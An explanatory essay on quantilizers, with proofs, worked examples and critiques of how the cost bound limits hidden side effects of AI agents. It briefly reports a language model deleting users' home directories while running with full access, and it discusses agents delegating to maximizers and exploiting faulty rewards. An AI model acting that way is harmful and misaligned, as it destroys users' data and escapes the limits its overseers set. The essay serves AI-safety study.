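# What the cost bound on quantilizers guarantees about side effects, and what it does not

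## What a quantilizer is and what its cost bound says

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that looks for a good action, not necessarily the best one. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions (for example, the actions a competent person would take), ranks those actions by how well they serve its goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction, say the top tenth. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the design in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. Any agent's goal leaves out some harms, and the design's main attraction is a short theorem that limits how much greater those harms can be, on average, than if actions were drawn from the trusted distribution. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool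 than a design ready to build.

### Goals that leave things out

Decision theorists describe a goal by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher the better the outcome serves the goal. An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it scores the action by its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold.

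A goal is bounded if its score has a maximum. For example, if an agent's task is to free 50 GB of disk space on a server, every plan that frees the space gets the same score. Making money on the stock market is an unbounded goal because there is always more money to make. MIRI uses this example to show what can go wrong, since a maximizer with this goal has no regard for whether it crashes the market.

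The crash would be a side effect, a change to the world that the agent's goal neither specifies nor forbids. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the room contains many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to do harm on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects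 what people want, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

A bounded goal removes only part of the problem. An agent that needs only 50 GB gains nothing by going further. Amodei and colleagues discuss the related idea of capping an agent's reward, and grant that a cap can prevent extreme strategies with a low probability and a huge payoff. But a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can still reach the cap by closing its eyes. The cap removes the extra reward for going to extremes but doesn't penalize bad ways of earning the ordinary reward.

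Deleting old log files on the server frees 50 GB, and so does deleting a colleague's only copy of a year's measurements. If both plans are sure to work, they have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first. If the agent instead estimates that deleting the logs will free enough space with probability 0.98 and deleting the measurements with probability 0.99, the expected utilities differ by 0.01, and a maximizer deletes the measurements. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could choose either plan. An agent with a limited goal may therefore choose a harmful plan because its utility function gives it no reason to avoid one, and this is the problem to test the quantilizer against.

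One family of remedies penalizes the agent for how much it changes the world, but that change is hard to measure well. As Amodei and colleagues point out, an agent penalized for every departure from the initial state will also resist changes from other sources, including other people's actions. Comparing the agent's behaviour with doing nothing also fails in some cases, because a robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if it suddenly does nothing. Amodei and colleagues also suggest starting from a policy that is safe but mediocre and improving on it. A quantilizer takes a similar approach. It needs a source of actions that already do little harm, but no measure of change.

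### How a quantilizer chooses

The agent's actions come from a base distribution, which gives each action a a probability p(a). The designer also sets the quantile fraction q, a number above 0 and at most 1. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. When q is not too small, sampling can approximate this procedure. For q = 0.1, the agent can draw a thousand plans from the base distribution, score them, keep the best hundred, and pick one of those with equal probability.

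For example, suppose the base distribution contains four plans with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, listed from the worst score to the best, and q is 0.1. The best plan fills half of the top tenth, so the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Part of the second-best plan's probability fills the other half, so the quantilizer also chooses that plan with probability 0.5. It never chooses the two worst plans. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lets the designer order plans with equal scores in any way, which matters more for bounded goals than it does here.

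At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and its utility function makes no difference. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent comes to resemble a maximizer. In Carey's definition, the limit is the best action among those to which the base distribution gives some probability, so the agent never takes an action with a base probability of zero, whatever the value of q and however well the action would score.

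Between the two ends, a quantilizer's choice depends on both the utility function, which favours results, and the base distribution, which favours ordinary actions. MIRI gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer that could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. A carelessly specified goal might give that strategy a high score. But human researchers would almost never adopt it, so a base distribution of their likely actions gives it a tiny probability, and a quantilizer that keeps a reasonable share of that distribution will seldom choose it.

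The same feature separates the quantilizer from the plain satisficer, although MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do the task, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. A quantilizer can also delegate this way, but its probability of doing so is limited in proportion to the probability of such delegation under the base distribution.

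### The bound and its proof

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm it does that the utility function leaves out. Hidden cost is never negative. Let C be the base cost, the expected hidden cost of one action drawn from the base distribution. The cost bound guarantees that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most C/q.

The proof has two steps, and Carey prints both, crediting the result to Taylor. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to action a. The quantilizer throws away a share 1 − q of the base probability and scales up what is left until it adds to 1 again, which means dividing it by q. An action well inside the top fraction therefore ends up with exactly p(a)/q. An action on the cut keeps at most its full base probability before the scaling, so it ends up with p(a)/q or less, and a discarded action ends up with zero. In every case

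Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

The probability ratio Q(a)/p(a), which measures how many times likelier an action has become, thus never exceeds 1/q.

For the second step, multiply both sides by c(a). Because c(a) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction. Adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = C/q,

where E_Q[c] is the expected hidden cost under the quantilizer. That is the whole proof.

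Applying the cost bound requires only an upper limit on the average cost under the base distribution, not knowledge of which actions are harmful or what kind of harm they do. Carey calls this limit k and uses it to derive a guarantee about overall performance. If true performance is the explicit score minus the hidden cost, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit score minus k/q. Lowering q raises the expected explicit score or leaves it unchanged, but it also increases k/q when k is above zero. A smaller q therefore improves the guarantee only if the expected explicit score rises by more than k/q does.

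The utility function plays no part in either step. It determines which actions survive the cut, but the ceiling of p(a)/q holds whichever actions those are. The bound therefore covers harm from mistaken estimates as well as from indifference, and real accidents often come from mistaken estimates. After users reported that the language model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the usual cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Running with full access and without a sandbox, the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, to set up a temporary one, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. A quantilizer choosing among the commands that administrators type could make the same mistake, but at most 1/q times as often as they do, provided that it really drew its commands from their distribution.

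### Fifty gigabytes on a shared server

Suppose an agent must free 50 GB on a server that several teams share. Each action is a complete plan, and the base distribution is what competent administrators do when they get this request. Their plans succeed 40% of the time and otherwise free too little, and 1 plan in 10,000 destroys data that other people need. Such a plan has a hidden cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, so the base cost C is 0.0001. The figures below assume that the agent correctly predicts which plans will work.

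| Quantile fraction q | Chance that the chosen plan frees 50 GB | Upper bound on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 40% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1 |

The second and third rows match the multiples in MIRI's summary, which are at most 10 times the base cost at q = 0.1 and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. The bound in the last row is useless because no plan can cost more than 1. At that setting the quantilizer keeps one ten-thousandth of the base distribution, and the destructive plans make up the same fraction. The theorem doesn't rule out that the plans it keeps are exactly the destructive ones.

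At every q, the worst case occurs when all the destructive plans are among those the quantilizer keeps. For example, with 10,000 equally likely plans, one of them destructive, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps 1,000. If the destructive plan frees the space and is among those 1,000, the agent picks it with probability 1 in 1,000, and the expected cost equals the bound. Otherwise the agent never picks it, and the expected cost is zero. The bound holds in both cases, so the operator can't use it to determine which one applies.

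*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, makes the same point with apples. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely to be good, even though nobody has inspected any of them. The survey also uses the formula to choose q. An operator who can accept an expected cost of r should set q to C/r. In the server example, someone who accepts a 1-in-2,000 chance of destroyed data (r = 0.0005) would set q to 0.2, and the agent would still free the space every time.

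### An average, and relative to the base

The bound limits the expected cost. In any one run on the server the hidden cost is either 0 or 1, and a bound of 0.001 does not guarantee that it will be 0. Over a thousand separate runs at q = 0.1, the bound allows up to one destroyed data set on average. The bound also depends on the base distribution. If the administrators had been ten times as careless, C would be 0.001 and the bound at q = 0.1 would be 0.01, with the agent and the proof unchanged.

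An operator may care less about the average than about the chance of a really bad outcome. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, supplies a limit on that chance. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches some level t is at most its expected value divided by t. (If the probability were higher, those cases alone would push the average above its stated value.) Applied to the cost bound, this gives

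P(c ≥ t) ≤ C/(qt)

for a quantilizer. On the server, with t = 1, the chance of destroyed data at q = 0.1 is at most 0.001. That is the same figure as before, because a cost that can only be 0 or 1 has an expected value equal to the probability of a 1.

Markov's inequality is more useful when harms differ in size. Suppose we measure hidden cost in days of work lost by other people, and the administrators' plans cause an average loss of 0.01 days. At q = 0.1 the expected loss is at most 0.1 days, so the chance of losing 10 days or more is at most 1 in 100, and the chance of losing 100 days or more is at most 1 in 1,000. These limits use only the average loss, so they can be far too pessimistic. An operator who also knows how often the administrators cause a loss of 100 days or more can apply the first step of the proof to that event, which shows that the quantilizer causes it at most 1/q times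 as often. If the administrators cause it once in a million plans, the limit at q = 0.1 drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The proof is easier to accept than the bound's value is to settle. On one view, no stronger guarantee is possible. An operator who knows that ordinary actions do little harm on average, but not which ones are harmful, can only limit how much likelier any action becomes, and quantilization is, in MIRI's summary, optimal among the strategies that keep costs low in this sense. On the other view, the bound only restates its assumptions. It converts a small figure for the average harm of ordinary actions into a larger limit on the quantilizer's expected harm, so all the safety comes from whoever vouched for the small figure. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions behind this view, which are where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the average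 error within them.

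## The view that no stronger guarantee is possible

Taylor proved that no agent does better than a quantilizer when the operator knows only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most C under the base distribution. For any limit on hidden cost that another agent can guarantee, some quantilizer guarantees the same limit with at least as high an expected utility.

Carey gives a proof of a slightly more general version. The simpler argument below keeps the original assumption that the utility function leaves out only harms, not benefits that could offset them.

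### Why every action needs a cap

Suppose an agent of any design has the quantilizer's guarantee that, for every possible cost function, its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Let S(a) be the probability that this agent takes action a. The proof of the cost bound showed that the guarantee holds if S(a) is at most p(a)/q for every action. The converse is also true, so any agent with the guarantee must keep S(a) within that limit for every action.

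To see why, suppose the agent exceeds the cap on some action a\*, so that S(a\*) > p(a\*)/q. Now imagine an adversary who sets the hidden costs after seeing the agent's probabilities, and who must keep the average under the base distribution at C. The adversary gives a\* a cost of C/p(a\*) and every other action a cost of zero. The base average is then

p(a\*) × C/p(a\*) = C,

so nothing the operator knows rules these costs out. But the agent's expected hidden cost is

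S(a\*) × C/p(a\*) > C/q,

because S(a\*)/p(a\*) is greater than 1/q. The guarantee fails for this cost function, so an agent that keeps it for every cost function must respect the cap on every action.

In the server example, with 10,000 equally likely plans and C = 0.0001, the cap at q = 0.1 limits each plan's probability to 0.001. If an agent picks one plan with probability 0.002, the adversary can make that plan the destructive one, with a cost of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The agent's expected cost is then 0.002, twice the guaranteed limit.

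The cap is zero for any action that has zero probability under the base distribution. Harm from such an action doesn't affect the base average, so the adversary can make it as large as they like. Carey proves separately that an agent that gives any positive probability to such an action has no limit on its losses.

By the same reasoning, every agent's worst possible expected hidden cost is exactly C multiplied by its largest probability ratio. An agent that behaves ordinarily almost everywhere but makes a single action a thousand times more likely has a worst case of 1,000C.

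### Why the best actions come first

Among agents that break no cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. If an agent gives some probability to one action while a better-scoring action is still below its cap, moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility and breaks no cap. The agent with the highest expected utility must therefore fill the best action to its cap, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Each of these actions has probability p(a)/q, so the total reaches 1 when their base probabilities add up to q, which gives the quantilizer's distribution.

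In the earlier example of four plans, with q = 0.1, the cap on the best plan's probability is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The cap for the second-best plan is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which doesn't restrict it. The best plan therefore gets a probability of 0.5 and the second-best gets the remaining 0.5, as under the quantilizer's own rule.

### The worst case as a game

The proof takes q as given, but a game between the agent and the adversary shows how to choose it. The agent first picks its probabilities. The adversary then picks any hidden costs that average at most C under the base distribution. The agent's payoff is its expected utility minus its expected hidden cost, so utility and cost must share a unit, which the cost bound alone doesn't require. Carey states the agent's problem this way, as a search for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance.

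We can also think of the utility function as an estimate of what the operator really wants, off by at most C on average over ordinary actions. The errors could go in either direction, but underestimates would only help the agent, so in the worst case an adversary makes every error an overestimate, which is a hidden cost. The game is therefore a simple model of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking an objective once people use it as a target. An estimate can be accurate on average for ordinary actions and still be badly wrong about the rare action with the highest score.

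An agent's worst-case payoff is its expected utility minus C times its largest probability ratio. No agent whose largest ratio is 1/q has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer with that q, so an agent can always get its best worst-case payoff by quantilizing, and it only has to choose q. Suppose plans score between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform over those scores, and C is 0.005.

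| Quantile fraction q | Expected utility | Upper bound on expected hidden cost | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0005 |

The guaranteed payoff is 1 − q/2 − C/q, which is highest at q = √(2C), or 0.1. Lowering q further to 0.01 gains less than 0.05 in utility and leaves the guaranteed payoff no better than imitation's. If the base cost were four times as high, the best q would double to 0.2. If no q guaranteed a positive payoff and doing nothing were worth zero, the agent should do nothing.

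The second and third columns show a trade-off curve between expected utility and guaranteed cost, and no agent of any design can do better than this curve. Where the curve is flat, lowering q raises the cost bound without increasing expected utility. On the server, 40% of the administrators' plans free the space, so a quantilizer with q = 0.4 already succeeds every time, with a bound of 0.00025, and a smaller q would only raise the bound. If every action scored the same, no q below 1 would increase expected utility, so imitation would be best.

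In the table's example, the adversary does best by giving every plan that scores above 0.9 a hidden cost equal to the excess, so that a plan scoring 0.97 has a cost of 0.07, and giving all other plans no cost. The top tenth of plans then has an average cost of 0.05, and the base average is a tenth of that, 0.005, which is the most the bound allows. No plan is worth more than 0.9 once its cost is subtracted, so no agent can guarantee more than 0.9, which the quantilizer with q = 0.1 already guarantees.

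The adversary is hypothetical and represents the operator's ignorance. It also represents a selection effect, since a search for high scores tends to find actions whose scores are too high. It is less clear whether that effect justifies planning for the very worst case, and an operator who knows more about where the errors lie can be less pessimistic.

### Why an imitation bonus is not enough

A simpler agent that chooses the action with the highest value of U(a) + λ log p(a) does not provide the same guarantee as a quantilizer. Here U(a) is the action's expected utility, and λ sets the weight of a bonus for ordinary actions. Because log p(a) falls as an action gets rarer, the agent gives up some utility to avoid strange plans. But it still takes its chosen action with probability 1, so its probability ratio on that action is 1/p(a).

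With 10,000 equally likely plans on the server, every plan gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice. The agent picks the same plan a maximizer would, with a probability ratio of 10,000. If that plan is the destructive one, the expected cost is 1.

When some plans are more common than others, the bonus does make the agent favour the more common ones, and the ratio is smaller. This protection weakens as plans are described in more detail. Plans that differ only in the order of two commands then count as different actions, and each has a smaller base probability than the two together. Carey considers the limiting case, a continuum of actions in which each action has a base probability of zero. In that case, any agent that takes one fixed action can do arbitrarily badly, including every agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and imitation. Carey knew of no published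 method for combining reward and imitation that wasn't a variation on such a sum. One method added an initial phase of pure imitation, and another ignored demonstrations that did worse than the system expected to do itself, but neither was designed to handle errors in the reward.

Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that expected utility is linear in the agent's probabilities, so some single action always does at least as well as any random mix of actions. The imitation bonus doesn't change this, because it just adds a number to each action's utility. The agent has no reason to randomize unless its objective is nonlinear in those probabilities.

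A penalty on KL divergence, an average measure of how far one distribution departs from another, does supply a reason. It amounts to the imitation bonus plus a reward for spreading probability across plans. Ortega and Lee give the resulting agent's probabilities as proportional to p(a)e^(βU(a)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If utilities are bounded, this agent's largest probability ratio is finite, so it has its own cost guarantee. But it gets less utility than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. In the table's example, a KL-penalized agent whose largest ratio is 10 has an expected utility of about 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer, because it still gives some probability to plans below the top tenth.

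Ortega and Lee also prove that the KL penalty is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. This adversary incurs a penalty of p(a)e^(βc) for assigning a harm of c to an action with base probability p(a), so the penalty rises exponentially with the harm. With β = 1 and a base probability of 0.0001, a harm of 20 incurs a penalty of about 48,500. In the quantilizer's game, the same harm uses up only 0.002 of the adversary's budget, because the amount used is just probability times harm. The KL-penalized agent is therefore the right choice when harms become rare very quickly as they grow.

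In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to the reward such penalties guard against, for KL divergence and a wider family of related measures. The agent's performance is at least the value of its penalized objective for any changed reward within a limited set, which depends on the measure, the strength of the penalty and the reference distribution. The quantilizer's guarantee, by contrast, covers every non-negative cost function with the assumed average under the base distribution, including one that assigns enormous harm to a single rare action.

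### Cutting off the top

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, which seems odd if the worst failures come from extreme optimization. It could instead sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th percentile.

In the worst-case game, sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles and always taking the 99th-percentile action both do worse than the 0.1-quantilizer. Sampling between those percentiles keeps 9% of the base distribution, so the largest probability ratio is 1/0.09, or about 11.1, compared with 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Expected utility also falls, because the agent no longer samples the best-scoring plans. In the table's example, the guaranteed payoff drops from 0.90 to about 0.889. Excluding the top percentile doesn't avoid the harm, because the adversary can place it among the remaining actions. Always taking the 99th-percentile action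 is even worse, for the same reason that the imitation bonus fails.

The suggestion makes more sense when the operator knows something about where the harm is. Suppose all of the hidden cost in the same example lies in the top 1% of plans. The 0.1-quantilizer picks one of those plans a tenth of the time, and its payoff is 0.90. An agent that samples between the 90th and 99th percentiles avoids them all and gets 0.945. More generally, if the utility function's reliability falls fast enough towards the top of the ranking, cutting off the top can be optimal.

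With still more knowledge, the agent needn't randomize at all. If each score is the true value plus an error, and the operator knows how both vary, the operator can calculate which percentile has the highest expected true value, and the agent can always take the action at that percentile. But when very large errors are fairly common, small mistakes about how the errors vary can change the answer a lot. The quantilizer gives up these gains for a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing where the errors are.

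### Learnable costs

Guarding against every cost function also raises a computational problem. No efficient general method is known for finding the quantilizer's actions when good ones are very rare. A developer also cannot train a model to do well in the worst-case game in the ordinary way, because training requires a score and the developer cannot observe the hidden cost. One proposed remedy is to guard only against cost functions that a machine-learning model could represent and learn. The developer would train two models together, one to choose actions and the other to find a cost function that makes those actions look much worse than the base distribution's.

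For moderate values of q, the agent can avoid the problem by sampling. But at q = 0.000001 only about one draw in a million is good enough to keep, and the agent would have to search for good actions directly.

One way to police such a search without learning the true cost is a betting game. A second system sees actions drawn equally often from the agent and the base distribution, and may stake any amount on each. It wins its stake if the action came from the agent and loses 1/q times its stake if the action came from the base distribution. It profits on average only if its average stake on the agent's actions is more than 1/q times its average stake on base actions. If no possible betting rule makes a profit, the agent satisfies the quantilizer's guarantee for every cost function, because any cost function can serve as a betting rule, with each action's cost as the stake. But a real bettor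 can use only the rules it is able to learn, so this game too guards only against learnable costs.

The restriction can weaken the guarantee a great deal. Suppose the bettor on the server sees only the text of the commands and can't tell whether a file is someone's only copy. A group of similar-looking deletion plans has a base probability of 0.05, and one plan in the group, with a base probability of 0.0001, destroys a colleague's measurements. At q = 0.1, the bettor can limit the group's total probability to 0.5, but it can't stop the agent from putting all of that probability on the destructive plan, making it 5,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

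Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a similar route in reinforcement learning. They assume that the true reward has a certain correlation with the reward the designer wrote down, over the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters. Their agent maximizes its performance under the worst reward that fits this assumption. A second version also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so a designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the agent is vulnerable to. In five test environments, both versions had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalizes the agent for departing from the reference policy.

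Liu and colleagues' adversary has less freedom than the quantilizer's because they also fix how widely the true reward varies under the reference policy. For an action with a base probability of 0.0001, a limit on the average alone allows a harm of 10,000 times C, while a limit on the standard deviation allows only about 100 times that deviation. Neither limit applies to actions that the reference policy never takes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary can make the reward for those actions arbitrarily bad, and their guarantee of improvement covers only agents that avoid those actions, as a quantilizer does by construction.

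## The view that the bound only restates its assumptions

Critics of quantilization accept the proof of the cost bound and the proof that no other agent can improve on it, but they object that neither proof makes anything safe. They argue that if the figure for the average harm of ordinary actions is wrong, the bound is wrong too, and that a designer who can justify the figure has already done the hard part of making the agent safe.

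The guarantee is also never better than the one for plain imitation, because C/q is never below C. Suppose an operator will accept one disaster in a million runs and needs q = 0.01 to get useful work done. The base distribution must then cause no more than one disaster in a hundred million runs, and nobody has watched administrators handle enough requests to establish that rate. The optimality result doesn't help, since the best guarantee available to an ignorant operator may still be too weak to use.

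This complaint fits a general lesson that the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong drew in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015). He wrote that anyone who wants a property has to define it and then code it, and shouldn't assume that some other approach will supply it automatically. A quantilizer relies on its base distribution instead of a definition of harm.

### The risk setting

Besides its questions about trusted distributions, *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. The operator needs that level and an estimate of C to set q, and the estimate can easily be wrong. If a kind of plan occurs once in 10,000, an inspector who examines 1,000 of the administrators' plans will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the operator then sets C too low, the formula makes q too small.

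Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote the survey, also warn that the operator gets "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk", until the agent fails, possibly without warning. They base this warning on what they call extremal Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which a score is misleading only among extreme actions. Weak optimization selects ordinary actions, so it may not reveal the problem.

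Two invented tasks show how this could happen. In each, an agent chooses among 10,000 equally likely plans. The ten best-scoring plans each score 1 and have a hidden cost of 10, in the same unit as the score. The other 9,990 plans are harmless. In task A, 990 of these harmless plans score 0.8 and the other 9,000 score 0.2. In task B, they all score 0.2. The base cost is 0.01 in both tasks.

| Quantile fraction q | Expected hidden cost (A and B) | Expected score, A | Score minus cost, A | Expected score, B | Score minus cost, B |
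|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01 | 0.260 | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.191 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.320 | 0.300 | 0.202 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.208 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.820 | −0.180 | 0.280 | −0.720 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 | −9 | 1 | −9 |

The operator sees only the scores, which rise in both tasks every time q falls. In task A, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 improves the true result, but lowering it again to 0.01 makes the true result negative while raising the score slightly. At q = 0.001 every run is harmful, but runs at q = 0.1 give the operator little warning of this. The agent picks a harmful plan in only one of 100 runs at that setting, so an operator who watches twenty runs has an 82% chance of seeing no harm.

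An operator who knew C would not be surprised, because the bound equals the actual expected cost in every row, and at q = 0.01 it is as large as the highest possible score. The warning therefore applies to someone who has underestimated C. An operator who believes C is 0.0001 would calculate a bound of 0.01 at q = 0.01, a hundredth of the true cost.

### When a good setting exists

Quantilization suits Task A, which has many mediocre harmless plans, fewer good harmless ones, and very few that score even higher by doing harm. Even then, the agent mostly picks mediocre plans if q is too large and picks only harmful ones if q is too small. The useful values of q lie in between, and their position depends both on how scores are spread across plans, which an operator could study, and on costs that the operator can't see.

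In task B, the only way to get a high score is to do harm, so no value of q does better than imitation. The problem is the score, and no method of selecting high-scoring plans can fix it. The cost bound still holds in task B, and at every q it is the same as in task A, so an operator can't use it to determine which of the two tasks the agent faces.

One variation keeps every plan that scores within some margin of the best. This rule is less likely to keep mediocre plans but more likely to keep only harmful ones. In task A, a margin of 0.2 keeps all 1,000 of the better plans, which gives the best result in the table, but a margin of 0.1 keeps only the ten harmful ones. The rule also has no fixed limit on the probability ratio, because the share of the base distribution it keeps depends on the scores.

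A designer could instead try to give the agent something like task A. Suppose an AI's goal is to make one paperclip, with no extra credit for a second, and the designer gives it a manipulator arm and simple machinery for melting steel. People can see how to make a paperclip with that equipment, so at least one safe plan should score close to the maximum. Many similar plans probably exist, so a quantilizer would have plenty of good, harmless plans to choose from. The margin rule may suit this case best because the designer knows the maximum score.

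This remedy gives some support to both sides. It shows that a designer can sometimes arrange the conditions under which quantilizing works. But the assurance that safe plans exist and outnumber harmful ones among the top scorers comes from people's predictions about the task, not from the theorem.

### A quantilizer as an optimizer with little output

itaibn0, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, makes a different objection in *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*. The claim is that a quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that can only choose strategies with a description of at most log₂(1/q) bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. At q = 0.01 that is about 6.6 bits. According to itaibn0, people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and had generally found the idea unsatisfactory.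 On this argument quantilizers are a failure too, because they amount to the same thing.

For the first half of the equivalence, suppose that each strategy with an n-bit description has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best such strategy and all those that score at least as well then make up at least that share of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ picks something at least as good as that best one.

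The converse uses a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. About one draw in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies, so the optimizer will almost certainly find one within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ draws. Writing down its position in the list takes about n bits. Both halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, and they require a way of describing strategies rich enough to include computer programs.

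The match is rough, as the example of a coffee-making robot shows. Suppose people who steer the robot by joystick succeed half the time, and a model imitates them perfectly. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 always succeeds if it can predict which attempts will work. An optimizer with two bits can choose the best of four imitated attempts, so it fails only when all four do, or 1 time in 16. With a third bit, it can choose among eight attempts and fails 1 time in 256.

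The equivalence concerns how much the agent achieves, and agents with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring of 100 fresh draws from the base distribution is doing best-of-N sampling with N = 100. It can only pick a plan that was drawn, and the chance of drawing a given plan at least once is at most 100 times its base probability. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 100C, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

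Suppose the agent instead uses the same 6.6 bits to choose from a fixed list of the 100 plans with the shortest descriptions. It always takes the best plan on the list, so its probability ratio on the server is 10,000, the same as a maximizer's. The limit on output is unchanged, but the expected cost can be 1 instead of at most 0.01. A short description doesn't indicate that a plan is safe either, since a command that erases a whole disk can be shorter than one that picks out the old log files.

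So the argument doesn't refute the bound. A limit on output does give the same protection when the options are random draws from a trusted distribution, but that is as much a reason to think better of such limits as to think worse of quantilizers. The argument does help the critics in another way, because the number of bits measures only how selective the agent is, not whether the things it selects from are harmless. If the base distribution consisted of random motor commands, almost all of which would just make the coffee robot twitch, q would have to be tiny for the robot to do anything useful, and nobody would have grounds for trusting what it did.

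Neither description covers harm from the search itself. For example, a program can corrupt nearby data by repeatedly reading one row of a computer's memory, an effect called rowhammer. If an agent did this while scoring its plans, a limit on the plan it chose would give no protection.

### The cost in performance

Researchers at Google DeepMind object to the tradeoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole. It discusses quantilizers and satisficers together as agents that optimize less strongly. The hope is that finding a way to exploit a faulty reward takes more optimization than doing the task as intended, so a weaker optimizer might miss the exploit even if its overseers couldn't have detected it.

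Shah and colleagues nevertheless do not expect the benefits of this safeguard to justify its drawbacks, because it "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". An agent looking for a shorter proof or a faster algorithm faces the same limit as one looking for loopholes in its reward, although the search for a proof may be harmless. They favour safeguards that target bad behaviour more directly, including better oversight during training and monitoring afterwards.

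The bound is loosest on tasks that people rarely accomplish. If one human attempt in a million succeeds, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, which makes its cost bound about a million times C. Shah and colleagues are planning for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across many tasks, and they treat abilities beyond any human's as a serious possibility. Human actions include few examples of such performance, perhaps none.

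Their judgement is a forecast, however, and they report no measurement of a quantilizer's performance. They say researchers have not tried most of the designs in this part of the paper on frontier systems, and name as an exception a training method that rewards an agent for steps an overseer approves of, but not for later results. They also call for more experiments on how much each design reduces performance.

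The word "uniformly" could also mislead. A given q restricts every search equally, but the loss in performance depends on the task and the base distribution. In the server example, a quantilizer with q = 0.4 performs as well as a maximizer.

### The reply from limited tasks

Defenders of the bound can grant much of this. Every theorem draws its conclusion from its premises, and a theorem is useful if the premises are easier to check than the conclusion. The bound starts from what people ordinarily do, which employers can observe and whose risks they already accept, and draws a conclusion about an agent that searches for high scores and may choose plans nobody has examined. Without the bound, an operator who knew that administrators seldom destroy data could not tell how often an agent choosing among their plans might do so.

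A quantilizer does not need a formal specification of the missing harms, and attempts to write them into the goal have a poor record. Taylor et al. (2016), a different paper from the one that introduced quantilizers, consider asking a system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". A plan that multiplied robotic laboratories might speed up the experiments but badly damage the biosphere. They observe that simple attempts to specify this kind of goal formally usually reward behaviour that nobody intended.

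A relative guarantee can also be fairly strong when people often succeed at the task. Suppose the administrators on the server keep trying new plans until one frees the space. With a 40% success rate they need 2.5 attempts on average, so their expected hidden cost is 2.5C if the attempts are independent. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 succeeds on its first attempt, and the bound on its expected hidden cost is also C/0.4 = 2.5C. An operator who would let people keep trying until they succeeded has already accepted that much expected harm.

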